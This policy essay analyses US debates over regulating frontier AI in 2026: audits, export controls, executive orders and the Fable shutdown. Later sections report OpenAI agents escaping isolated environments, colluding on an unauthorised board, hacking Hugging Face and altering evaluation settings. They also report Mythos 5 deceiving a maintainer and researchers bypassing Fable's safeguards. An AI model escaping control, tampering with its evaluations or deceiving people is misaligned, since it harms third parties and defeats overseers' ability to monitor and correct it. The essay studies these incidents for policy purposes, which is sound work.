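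Hammond wants the state to do more. He told The Blaze that the country needs a strong but law-abiding state to enforce property, contracts and rights. An accelerationist could reply that a state this strong could also watch everyone. Hammond relies on the law to restrain the state, while Ball trusts legal texts less and wants other powerful institutions to restrain it.

Ball (2026) wrote *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on his team's blog, after joining OpenAI. In it he shares a concern raised in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that rulers will no longer need their people once machines do the work. He opposes spreading AI as widely as possible, though that might seem the natural answer for a classical liberal, because he thinks power is badly balanced in a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions. He compares a good order to the solar system, where bodies of different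 sizes hold one another in place. He argues that no company, small group of companies or government should dominate, and that any collective action against the worst risks should be "as narrow and modest as possible."

### Defensive accelerationism

In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a position between the two sides that he called d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought that its direction matters as well as its speed. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as air filters that remove viruses from public buildings and software mathematically proven to be free of certain kinds of security flaws.

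Buterin prefers defences that need no central authority. An air filter, for example, protects everyone in the room, including people who distrust the government, and nobody has to decide who is dangerous. Hammond wrote in August 2023 that speeding up defensive AI "may be our best hope," so both men would start by building defences. Hammond also wants officials to watch the frontier labs in case the defences come too late.

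But some of Buterin's ideas are more drastic than anything in Ball's plans. In January 2025 he considered what to do if defences were not enough. He first suggested making the users, operators and developers of AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would equip large AI computers with chips that needed fresh permission from international bodies every week. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

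### Export controls

Export controls are awkward for supporters of free trade. If an American company sells advanced chips to a Chinese lab, both gain, but the lab may use the chips to train a model that can attack American hospitals. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until 2026, argued for selling more chips abroad so that foreign developers would depend on American technology. In May 2026, Ball instead called for tighter controls on advanced chips, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

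A month later Ball attacked controls on models, after the administration restricted foreign access to frontier models with "about 90 minutes' notice." He told The Cognitive Revolution that this confirmed foreign partners' fear that Americans would switch off the models when angry. The two positions are compatible because a chip can train models for years after the sale and the seller cannot recall it, whereas a model that runs in an American data centre stays under its developer's control. The developer can cut off a single dangerous customer without cutting off every foreign hospital and bank.

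Hammond told The Blaze that "getting to advanced AI first will have major national security implications." Arguments for chip controls usually start from this premise, but it can also support Sacks's position. Sales to China might protect the American lead if they paid for American research and kept Chinese firms from developing their own chips. China has since restricted purchases of American chips, which Ball said had surprised him. This weakens the argument for sales because Chinese firms won't come to depend on chips they don't buy, even if Washington lets companies sell them.

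### The Ball and Buchanan article

For a time, a deal with accelerationists seemed possible. At the end of 2025, Ball proposed combining federal preemption, which the technology industry wanted, with safety rules for frontier AI. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht welcomed the response to this proposal but saw people on both sides who thought they didn't need to compromise. Some on the technology side asked why they should compromise when they held "all the cards."

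On 4 May 2026, Ball and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* in The New York Times (Ball, 2026). They warned that AI would "overwhelm the capacity of a distracted and sclerotic U.S. government" unless Washington changed course. They asked Congress to require AI companies to have independent experts audit their safety claims and methods under government supervision. Ball's plan from the previous year had let companies refuse an audit.

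*The Federal AI Moat*, published in the newsletter The Dossier, attacked the article and called compulsory audits "a textbook regulatory moat," meaning a barrier that protects established companies from newcomers. The newsletter noted that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic, as the article had disclosed, and that the main evidence of danger was Anthropic's own announcement of Mythos. It also treated Ball as an ally of Anthropic because his think tank had defended the company against the Pentagon.

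Ball answered charges of this kind the next day in "Before Leviathan Wakes", writing on Hyperdimensional that nobody needed "byzantine theories" in which he was secretly pursuing regulatory capture or was a "closet EA." EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has funded much of the research on AI safety. The name "e/acc" is a joke at its expense, so accelerationists use "EA" as an insult. The label fits Ball badly, since many effective altruists who work on AI worry mainly about human extinction, though he and they can want the same audit for different reasons.

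### Would audits protect the big companies?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Accusations of regulatory capture are worth taking seriously because company leaders have admitted that it can happen. Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted in June 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg offered in 2018 to help Congress regulate social media. He said that complying with more rules was something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do," while a smaller one might struggle.

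A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.025 percent of it, and a start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay 25 percent. The Dossier gives the example of a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin. Chau makes the same complaint about an earlier federal reporting rule, citing an estimate that a business might need up to 1,140 hours to comply, which would cost $228,000 at $200 an hour.

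Whether such costs protect the big companies depends on who has to pay them. The federal rule that Chau cites was a proposal for developers of the very largest models, for whom $228,000 would be a negligible expense. The seven engineers would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds and pay nothing. The objection is stronger for companies just above those thresholds. A company with $60 million in revenue would spend about 8 percent of it on a $5 million audit, although a company that spends enough on AI to be covered could probably afford it.

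The Dossier also asks who the auditors would be. Most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a lab or for a group that lab staff help fund, so auditors may think that whatever Anthropic or OpenAI already does is right. Ball's June version of the plan reduces this danger at first, since an auditor would check each lab against that lab's own framework. The danger returns when auditors or officials write common standards, because they would probably start from what the largest labs do. A newcomer with a safer but unusual method might then fail the audit.

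Britain's institute reached conclusions about Mythos similar to Anthropic's, so the evidence no longer comes only from the company. Buchanan's tie to Anthropic is still a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false.

In June, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) remarked that when the main author of the government's AI plan joins a leading AI company, it gets harder to see the line between writing the rules and benefiting from them. Ball said on Hyperdimensional that he had been thinking about joining a lab for a few months when OpenAI approached him, so he may have been considering such a job when he wrote the May article. But he had published his plan for private auditors a year earlier, and The Dossier had accused him of serving Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. His new job gives readers more reason to examine his future arguments, especially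 about which companies a law should cover.

### Does denying the risks keep regulation away?

The AI industry has also spent heavily to prevent regulation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and its first backers included Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ball works for OpenAI and supports the kind of law that Brockman has helped fund a campaign against. O'Farrell (2026), a former partner in Andreessen's firm, objected to this spending in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*.

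According to Leicht, the cryptocurrency industry had spent heavily against a few candidates, and their defeats frightened the rest of Congress. Leading the Future tried to do the same, starting with Alex Bores, a New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leicht thinks Bores was a poor choice, because his ideas were moderate enough for many people in the AI industry and the attacks brought him publicity and donations. Writing before the primary, Leicht warned that Bores might well lose, but argued that a campaign meant to scare politicians fails if they can't tell whether it works.

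Like Ball, Leicht thinks stalling will lead to worse laws. Accelerationists who insist that no law is necessary can't help design one. Meanwhile, Leicht expects the least careful companies to cause harm that turns the public against all of them. By the 2028 presidential primaries, moderate politicians will need an answer to rivals who want to stop AI, and accelerationists won't have given them one. Leicht wants the industry to support a federal law that includes outside oversight and help for workers.

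Juan Londono, a technology analyst at the Cato Institute, fears the opposite. He argues in the Washington Examiner that if the administration abandons its light approach now, it will probably impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. He thinks giving way once teaches officials to panic at each advance.

Whether Ball or Londono is right depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Suppose that after a major AI attack, Congress would pass a harsh law with 80 percent probability if no rules existed, but only 50 percent if a modest law was already in place. Without an attack, suppose the modest law has a 20 percent chance of growing into a harsh one, while the chance of a harsh law starting from nothing is 5 percent. If p is the chance of an attack, then:

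chance of a harsh law after passing a modest one = 0.5p + 0.2(1 − p)

chance of a harsh law after passing nothing = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)

These are equal when p is one third. For someone who wants to avoid harsh laws, Ball's advice is better if an attack is more likely than that, and Londono's is better if it is less likely. The figures are invented, but they show how two people with the same aim can reach opposite conclusions.

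California offers some evidence that delay works. Opponents stopped SB 1047 in 2024, and the law that followed was lighter. But many of them accepted that the risks existed and wanted a better bill, so the case is weak evidence that denying the risks works. In Washington, delay lasted only weeks. In May 2026 Sacks, who had left the White House, called Trump to argue against an executive order on AI, and Trump postponed it hours before the signing, according to Nonzero's *This Week's TACO*. The administration restricted new models the following month.

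### Cato, the R Street Institute and Reason

The main libertarian and free-market organisations are more suspicious of AI laws than Ball, but their positions differ. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, is closest to the older libertarian view of the internet. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, its senior fellow Adam Thierer told Congress that America leads in digital technology because politicians in the 1990s let it be "born free." He wants one national standard instead of fifty state ones. In September 2026, he and a colleague attacked a bill to ban superintelligence in R Street's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism*. Ball also opposes bans and, like Thierer, wants a single federal law, but his would require disclosure and outside checks.

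Reason's main concern is consumers. Its editor at large, Nick Gillespie, argued in June that Anthropic and OpenAI might dislike the new federal controls on their products but that customers would suffer most. The Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine, has nonetheless approved of SB 53's narrow scope, so it objects mainly to broad or self-serving rules.

Cato's writers disagree among themselves. Frazier wants Congress to pass a law, with an expiry date and regular reviews, that requires the government to vet the most capable models before release. He argues that the president cannot legally set up such a system alone, and that CAISI needs far more money and staff. He wants safe models to reach the public quickly, but a compulsory check before release is close to licensing and goes further than anything Ball has proposed.

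Londono is more cautious, but he no longer argues only for keeping the present approach. After the November elections he wrote, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), that many new members wanted heavy regulation but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He saw a chance for a light law that would address people's main concerns without holding back innovation. A month earlier, the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) had said that a federal framework for frontier AI could help if it displaced state laws. Ball agrees with both points. Agreement on compulsory audits is harder, because Londono has warned against rigid rules for a technology that changes quickly.

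| Issue | Accelerationists | Hammond and Ball | Cato, R Street and Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Andreessen and Chau think the warnings do more harm than good | A real danger that needs some rules now | Frazier accepts the danger; others stress the cost of rules |
| Open release | Release models quickly and let people adapt | Usually good, but too risky for some frontier models | Frazier would delay public access to the strongest hacking tools |
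| The state's role | Defend the country and leave developers alone | Hammond wants officials to watch the labs; Ball wants private auditors in between | As small as possible, though Frazier wants federal vetting |
| Federal law | Displace state laws and put little in their place | Ball would displace them with disclosure and audits | Cato and R Street want one light national standard |
| Acting early | Fight new rules for as long as possible | Ball thinks a modest law now may prevent a harsh one later | Londono thinks giving way now will bring harsher rules |

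## What happened when the US government intervened in 2026?

In March 2026 Cowen predicted that a federal government with no say over powerful AI would suddenly try to seize control. On 5 May Ball used this prediction to argue for a modest law. By the end of June, officials had driven Anthropic's best public model offline and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its newest one. The prediction was accurate in the short run, but it is harder to tell whether a lack of rules caused the intervention or officials would have acted anyway.

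Only events after the prediction can test it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had already begun when Cowen wrote, and Ball treated it as a warning, so the dispute can't also count as confirmation.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful use," according to the Hoover Institution's summary of a podcast in which Ball discussed the dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage, and it lets the Pentagon keep their products out of its contracts. Other customers can still buy from the company.

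The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

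Nearly every AI company updates its models and can change how they behave, so the Pentagon could use the same argument against any of these companies. The dispute was about the terms of a sale, so a law requiring Anthropic to publish its safety tests would not have settled it.

### A request about Mythos

Anthropic said that Mythos, the model it withheld from general release in April, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to trusted partners, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon offered a similar model to its own selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, raised the idea of approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and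 other White House officials pushed back.

Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more customers. Officials seemed to fear that the model would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no legal power to block a release and no threshold for deciding when to intervene. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have further damaged its relations with the government. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

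At the same time, the White House was reportedly preparing guidance to let federal agencies use Mythos, despite the Pentagon's label treating Anthropic as too risky to buy from. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic intelligence service, had tested the model and were reportedly impressed. Part of the government was also worried about getting enough of Anthropic's product.

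### Executive Order 14409

On 21 May, President Trump postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He was reportedly worried that it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. The draft would have asked companies to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version that lowered the limit to 30 days.

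In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models." Officials would also design a voluntary framework that let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose which other organisations would get early access.

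The 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to give the model to those other partners, not to the public. If a lab planned to give a model to banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, it could offer the model to the government from 2 August. The order doesn't specify how long the lab must then wait before a public release. It also covers only hacking ability. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would fall outside it, although Ball considers both dangers catastrophic.

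Trump specified in section 3(c) that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limit applies only to section 3. In section 5, Trump left every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used some of them ten days later.

Much of the rest of the order concerns cyber defence. The Treasury would set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and the federal cybersecurity agency would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. Few writers in this debate would object, since these measures put no duties on AI developers.

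### Fable goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests related to hacking. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a model this capable (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). On 10 June Anthropic published a policy paper asking that governments be given the power to block risky models (Constantin, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026).

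The government blocked Anthropic's own models two days later. At 5:23 on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

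Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman called the result a de facto ban. Ball lost access too. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he had just used Fable to critique a 70-page expert rebuttal in a federal energy case.

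The two sides still disagree about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had heard about it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less serious technique, which got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including one of its own cheapest and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could write the code.

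Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but others can repeat the test because the eight models were already in use. The outcome of the dispute also fits the company's account better. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June. Such a narrow fix would not have been enough if the workaround had exposed everything the model could do. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, adds that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

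Personal relations may also have mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that officials had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and complained that he did not take the problem seriously enough. Instead of shutting the model down, Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need to.

The government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026). Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share information on misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for government research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The word "approve"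 is hard to reconcile with a system in which no company needs approval.

### GPT-5.6 and the White House Accord

In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI complied and released it to a small set of approved customers. This was only a request, but after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI had good reason to expect something worse if it refused.

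The framework Trump had ordered was due on 1 August, but officials kept it confidential. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

By then the White House was leaning towards self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord promises "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the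 accord only "a start." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire an auditor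 on time but give it nothing to review until summer.

| Measure in 2026 | What the law required | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, February | Let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts | Anthropic sued, and the courts split |
| Request about Mythos, about the end of April | Nothing | Anthropic kept Mythos limited to selected partners |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Nothing from AI developers | Most leading labs already let the government test their models |
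| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals | Anthropic cut off everyone, then added a safeguard and made promises to the government |
| Request about GPT-5.6, late June | Nothing | OpenAI released it only to approved customers |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Nothing | Six companies promised audits, with the first deadlines on 31 December |

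The only measure that legally restricted the release of a model was the export-control order. It lasted 18 days.

### Hidden licensing or a light touch?

Ball and the CSIS analysts Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams read Executive Order 14409 in opposite ways. When Trump signed it, Ball argued that the supposedly voluntary programme would really be an involuntary licensing system. Mehta and Williams thought the order showed that accelerationists still ruled in the White House. They doubted it would change much, because most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. They also saw the cut from 90 days to 30 as a concession to the industry.

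On 26 June, Ball wrote on Hyperdimensional that the government's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. He had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, but he objected just as strongly to the treatment of its main rival. He was most bothered that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. In his view, even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the release of another model as capable as Mythos.

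Ball was right about how the government would behave, but it did not act through the order. The request about Mythos came a month before the order. The Fable restriction was based on export law, and officials had not yet finished the testing framework that Ball expected them to abuse. The Commerce Department could have sent Anthropic the same letter even if Trump had never signed the order.

The CSIS analysts read the text more accurately, but they wrongly inferred that the government had little interest in controlling releases. They were looking for regulation, and the administration was willing to control a company without regulating the industry. Arnold & Porter's lawyers came closest to predicting this. They noticed that the order did not say what would happen to a company that stayed out of the programme, and that agencies could fill this gap with their own incentives.

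Events since the summer support CSIS's view somewhat more. The accord is about as light as a government measure can be, but Anthropic now coordinates its launches with the government, according to the law firm Steptoe, and promised this only after losing its main product. It is hard to call a promise made in those conditions voluntary, and other labs saw what happened.

In June a lab could not find out which hacking abilities were acceptable, who would decide, how long the decision would take or where to appeal. This was not quite licensing either, since someone who fails a driving test knows what the examiner was looking for and can practise. A lab's safest strategy was to stay on good terms with officials. Opponents of licensing usually warn that it will reward political connections, and this informal version may have rewarded them more than written licensing rules would.

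### Would officials have acted anyway?

The officials' choice of law supports Cowen's explanation. They were worried about a flaw in a safeguard but had no law about safeguards, so they used an export law. It required Anthropic to sort customers by nationality, which the company couldn't do and which had little to do with the flaw. An official with the power to order a specific repair might have sent Anthropic a letter about its classifier and left the model online. Several observers drew this lesson. Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026), published the next day, treated the shutdown as further evidence of the need for a more stable regulatory system. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that until Congress acts, AI developers' main products can disappear with little notice.

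But the government already had a say when it acted. Anthropic had worked with it on testing for nearly two years and had spent weeks discussing the June order with at least four departments and offices. Cowen expected a government to intervene abruptly if it felt it had no control. This one did so even though it had early access to the models and a new order promising more. Cowen's defenders can reply that access didn't give officials control, because they could look at Fable before its release but had no agreed way to object to what they saw. If that is right, a law that offers officials only information may not satisfy them either. That is a problem for Ball, who wants a modest law partly to keep them from asking for more.

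Poor technical judgement could also explain the episode, which fits Hammond's worries better than Cowen's. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic claims, a skilled tester could have discovered this in an afternoon by trying the same request on an older model. CAISI has people with those skills, and Anthropic reports that they tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had reached that conclusion before 12 June and Lutnick had listened, there might have been no order. Clear rules would not have helped much if the people applying them misjudged the danger.

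Another possible explanation is hostility to Anthropic. Steptoe quotes Ball as saying he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery." The Pentagon had already labelled the company a risk, and its head, Pete Hegseth, had called Amodei "an ideological lunatic." But officials also restricted GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had much better relations with the administration. Hostility may therefore help explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request, but it doesn't explain why both had to hold back their models.

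Some invented numbers illustrate how little one year can settle. Suppose the chance of events like those of 2026 was 80 percent if missing rules drive officials to seize control, 70 percent if officials would intervene whatever the rules were, and 10 percent if this administration preferred to leave AI companies alone. Someone who had been evenly split between missing rules and a hands-off government should now put 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 percent, on missing rules. If the even split was instead between missing rules and intervention under any rules, the probability of missing rules should rise only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 percent.

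The events of 2026 therefore count against the view that a government friendly to the industry would leave it alone. They provide little evidence about whether a modest law would have prevented the intervention, because no comparable government had such a law when a model like Mythos appeared. The US administration was also unusual and already fighting one of the companies involved, so a different president might have acted differently under the same laws.

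The government also did not "take over the whole thing," as Cowen had put it. It interfered for a few weeks, gave way and then asked the companies to police themselves. The danger of a takeover may have been smaller than he and Ball thought, or no AI attack may yet have been bad enough to prompt one. Officials' conduct under the accord in 2027 will provide some further evidence. If they leave the six companies' new models alone, a limited role may be enough to satisfy them. Another sudden order against a company that had hired its auditor and kept its promises would count heavily against Ball's strategy.

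### Will officials abuse any safety power?

Many libertarians would draw a simpler lesson from the year: officials will misuse whatever power they have over AI companies, so Congress should not give them more. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (October 2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute wrote that the government's power to punish these companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected speech. He considers limits on the government just as urgent as limits on the companies.

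The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a similar objection to the language of safety laws, arguing that vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" invite political misuse. For example, an official who could suspend any model that posed a catastrophic risk might decide that a model which refuses military work weakens the country's defences, and that weak defences could be catastrophic. The Pentagon stretched a term in a similar way when it applied a label meant for the tools of foreign saboteurs to an American company that wanted limits in its contract. A federal court in California called this retaliation.

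But none of the powers that officials used in 2026 came from an AI safety law. They used procurement law against Anthropic in February and export law in June, and they needed no law to intervene with OpenAI. The absence of AI safety laws did not protect either company. Londono's argument is a good reason to restrict these older powers, but a weaker reason to reject a transparency rule, under which officials receive documents but cannot stop a release.

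Supporters of narrow statutes reply that careful drafting leaves officials less discretion. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk by the number of casualties and the cost of the damage. An official who wanted to punish a lab for its politics would have trouble making a contract dispute fit that definition, and even if he succeeded, the law would not let him block the lab's model. The FRONTIER Act is looser because its test of good safeguards weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. People can honestly disagree about either, so an official could pass off a bad-faith judgment as a sincere one.

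A company could challenge a suspension under the bill in court, but the events of 2026 suggest that courts are too slow to be the main protection. Anthropic waited about six months for the California ruling on a designation made in February. The Fable dispute ended in less than three weeks, when the company made concessions. A lab that is losing customers every day will usually prefer a bad deal now to a court victory months later. An automatic expiry date helps more, because the government then has to justify its order again while the company is still in business.

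Publishing the criteria would also help. The NSA decides in secret which models the June order covers, using a classified test and a confidential framework. If it treated two equally capable models differently, outsiders couldn't tell. Some details of a hacking test have to stay secret because they could help attackers, but the government could publish the level of ability that triggers a review and how long officials have to complete it.

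A narrow law can still fail if broader ones remain in force. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by barring other federal officials from restricting a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. But an official could cite a different reason, such as foreigners' access to the technology, as the Commerce Department did in June. To prevent this, Congress would also have to decide when export controls apply to a model that never leaves an American data centre.

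## Does their approach cover AI that acts against its developers' wishes?

Many AI safety advocates worry more about what AI systems will do on their own than about what people will do with them. A company can stop some terrorists from misusing a model by checking its customers' identities or by withholding the model from the public. Neither precaution stops an agent that breaks out of its developer's tests, because the agent has no customer and may run on a model the company never releases.

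When Ball argued for a modest law in May 2026, he counted only human misuse as catastrophic risk and said he was sceptical about existential risk. Hammond took loss of control more seriously but expected the gravest danger much later. In his 2023 scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation, alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) "turns out to get easier with scale." Safety tests in the scenario cover bias and ways users can trick a model. Weak AI agents leak onto the internet between 2024 and 2027, but a superintelligence that might escape control appears only shortly before 2045, when engineers want to switch it on.

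### What OpenAI's agents did

In May 2026 OpenAI was training a model to work with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. Patel (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that some tasks really were impossible because OpenAI had accidentally left out something the model needed, such as internet access. The agents ran on isolated computers and tried to get out. Over three months, three groups of cooperating agents formed. The first two ended, but each time the next group built on what remained.

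The second group attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information on how OpenAI would score them. The third group took over part of OpenAI's systems. In OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July and changed the settings of an evaluation. Patel finds this episode even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, did not investigate it.

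The attack was not very sophisticated. Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers called their methods noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. But OpenAI did not stop them in time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that warning signs had appeared two months earlier, and that OpenAI has acknowledged it should have responded faster to some of them. The attack is strong evidence that a leading lab can fail to notice what hundreds of its own agents are doing, though it does little to show that today's agents could defeat a well-defended target.

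OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project during a test the institute ran in July.

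Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* that OpenAI was also pausing part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI (November 2026) explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

### Why human misuse is too narrow a test

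Nobody misused OpenAI's agents, so the attack on Hugging Face falls outside Ball's definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage it might have done. The government also didn't notice the attack at the time. Officials spent the spring and early summer deciding who could use Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May and were very active online by June. In June, the government also cut off foreigners' access to Fable.

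Ball's reasons for regulating misuse apply equally to loss of control. A company worth $800 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, whether a criminal or one of its own AI agents caused it. Security agencies would be just as likely to seize a technology that attacked hospitals without human help. The company also bears more of the responsibility when no outsider is to blame. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) said that what happens inside frontier AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them."

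Scepticism about existential risk also doesn't justify leaving out loss of control. Someone who thinks AI will never wipe out humanity can still want labs to watch their agents closely, because an agent that shut down a few hundred hospitals would cause a catastrophe without threatening humanity's survival.

Some remedies that Ball and Hammond favour work whatever the source of an attack. If a power company repairs a flaw in its software, neither a hacker nor a rogue AI agent can exploit it. Others deal only with misuse. Giving trusted partners early access to a model, for example, keeps it away from criminals but doesn't help if the model causes trouble before anyone outside the lab has used it.

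### Ball on AI that builds AI

Ball's proposals go further than his definition. He published a two-part essay in Hyperdimensional on 5 and 12 February 2026. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he predicted that within a year or two each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. He wrote that this would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors."

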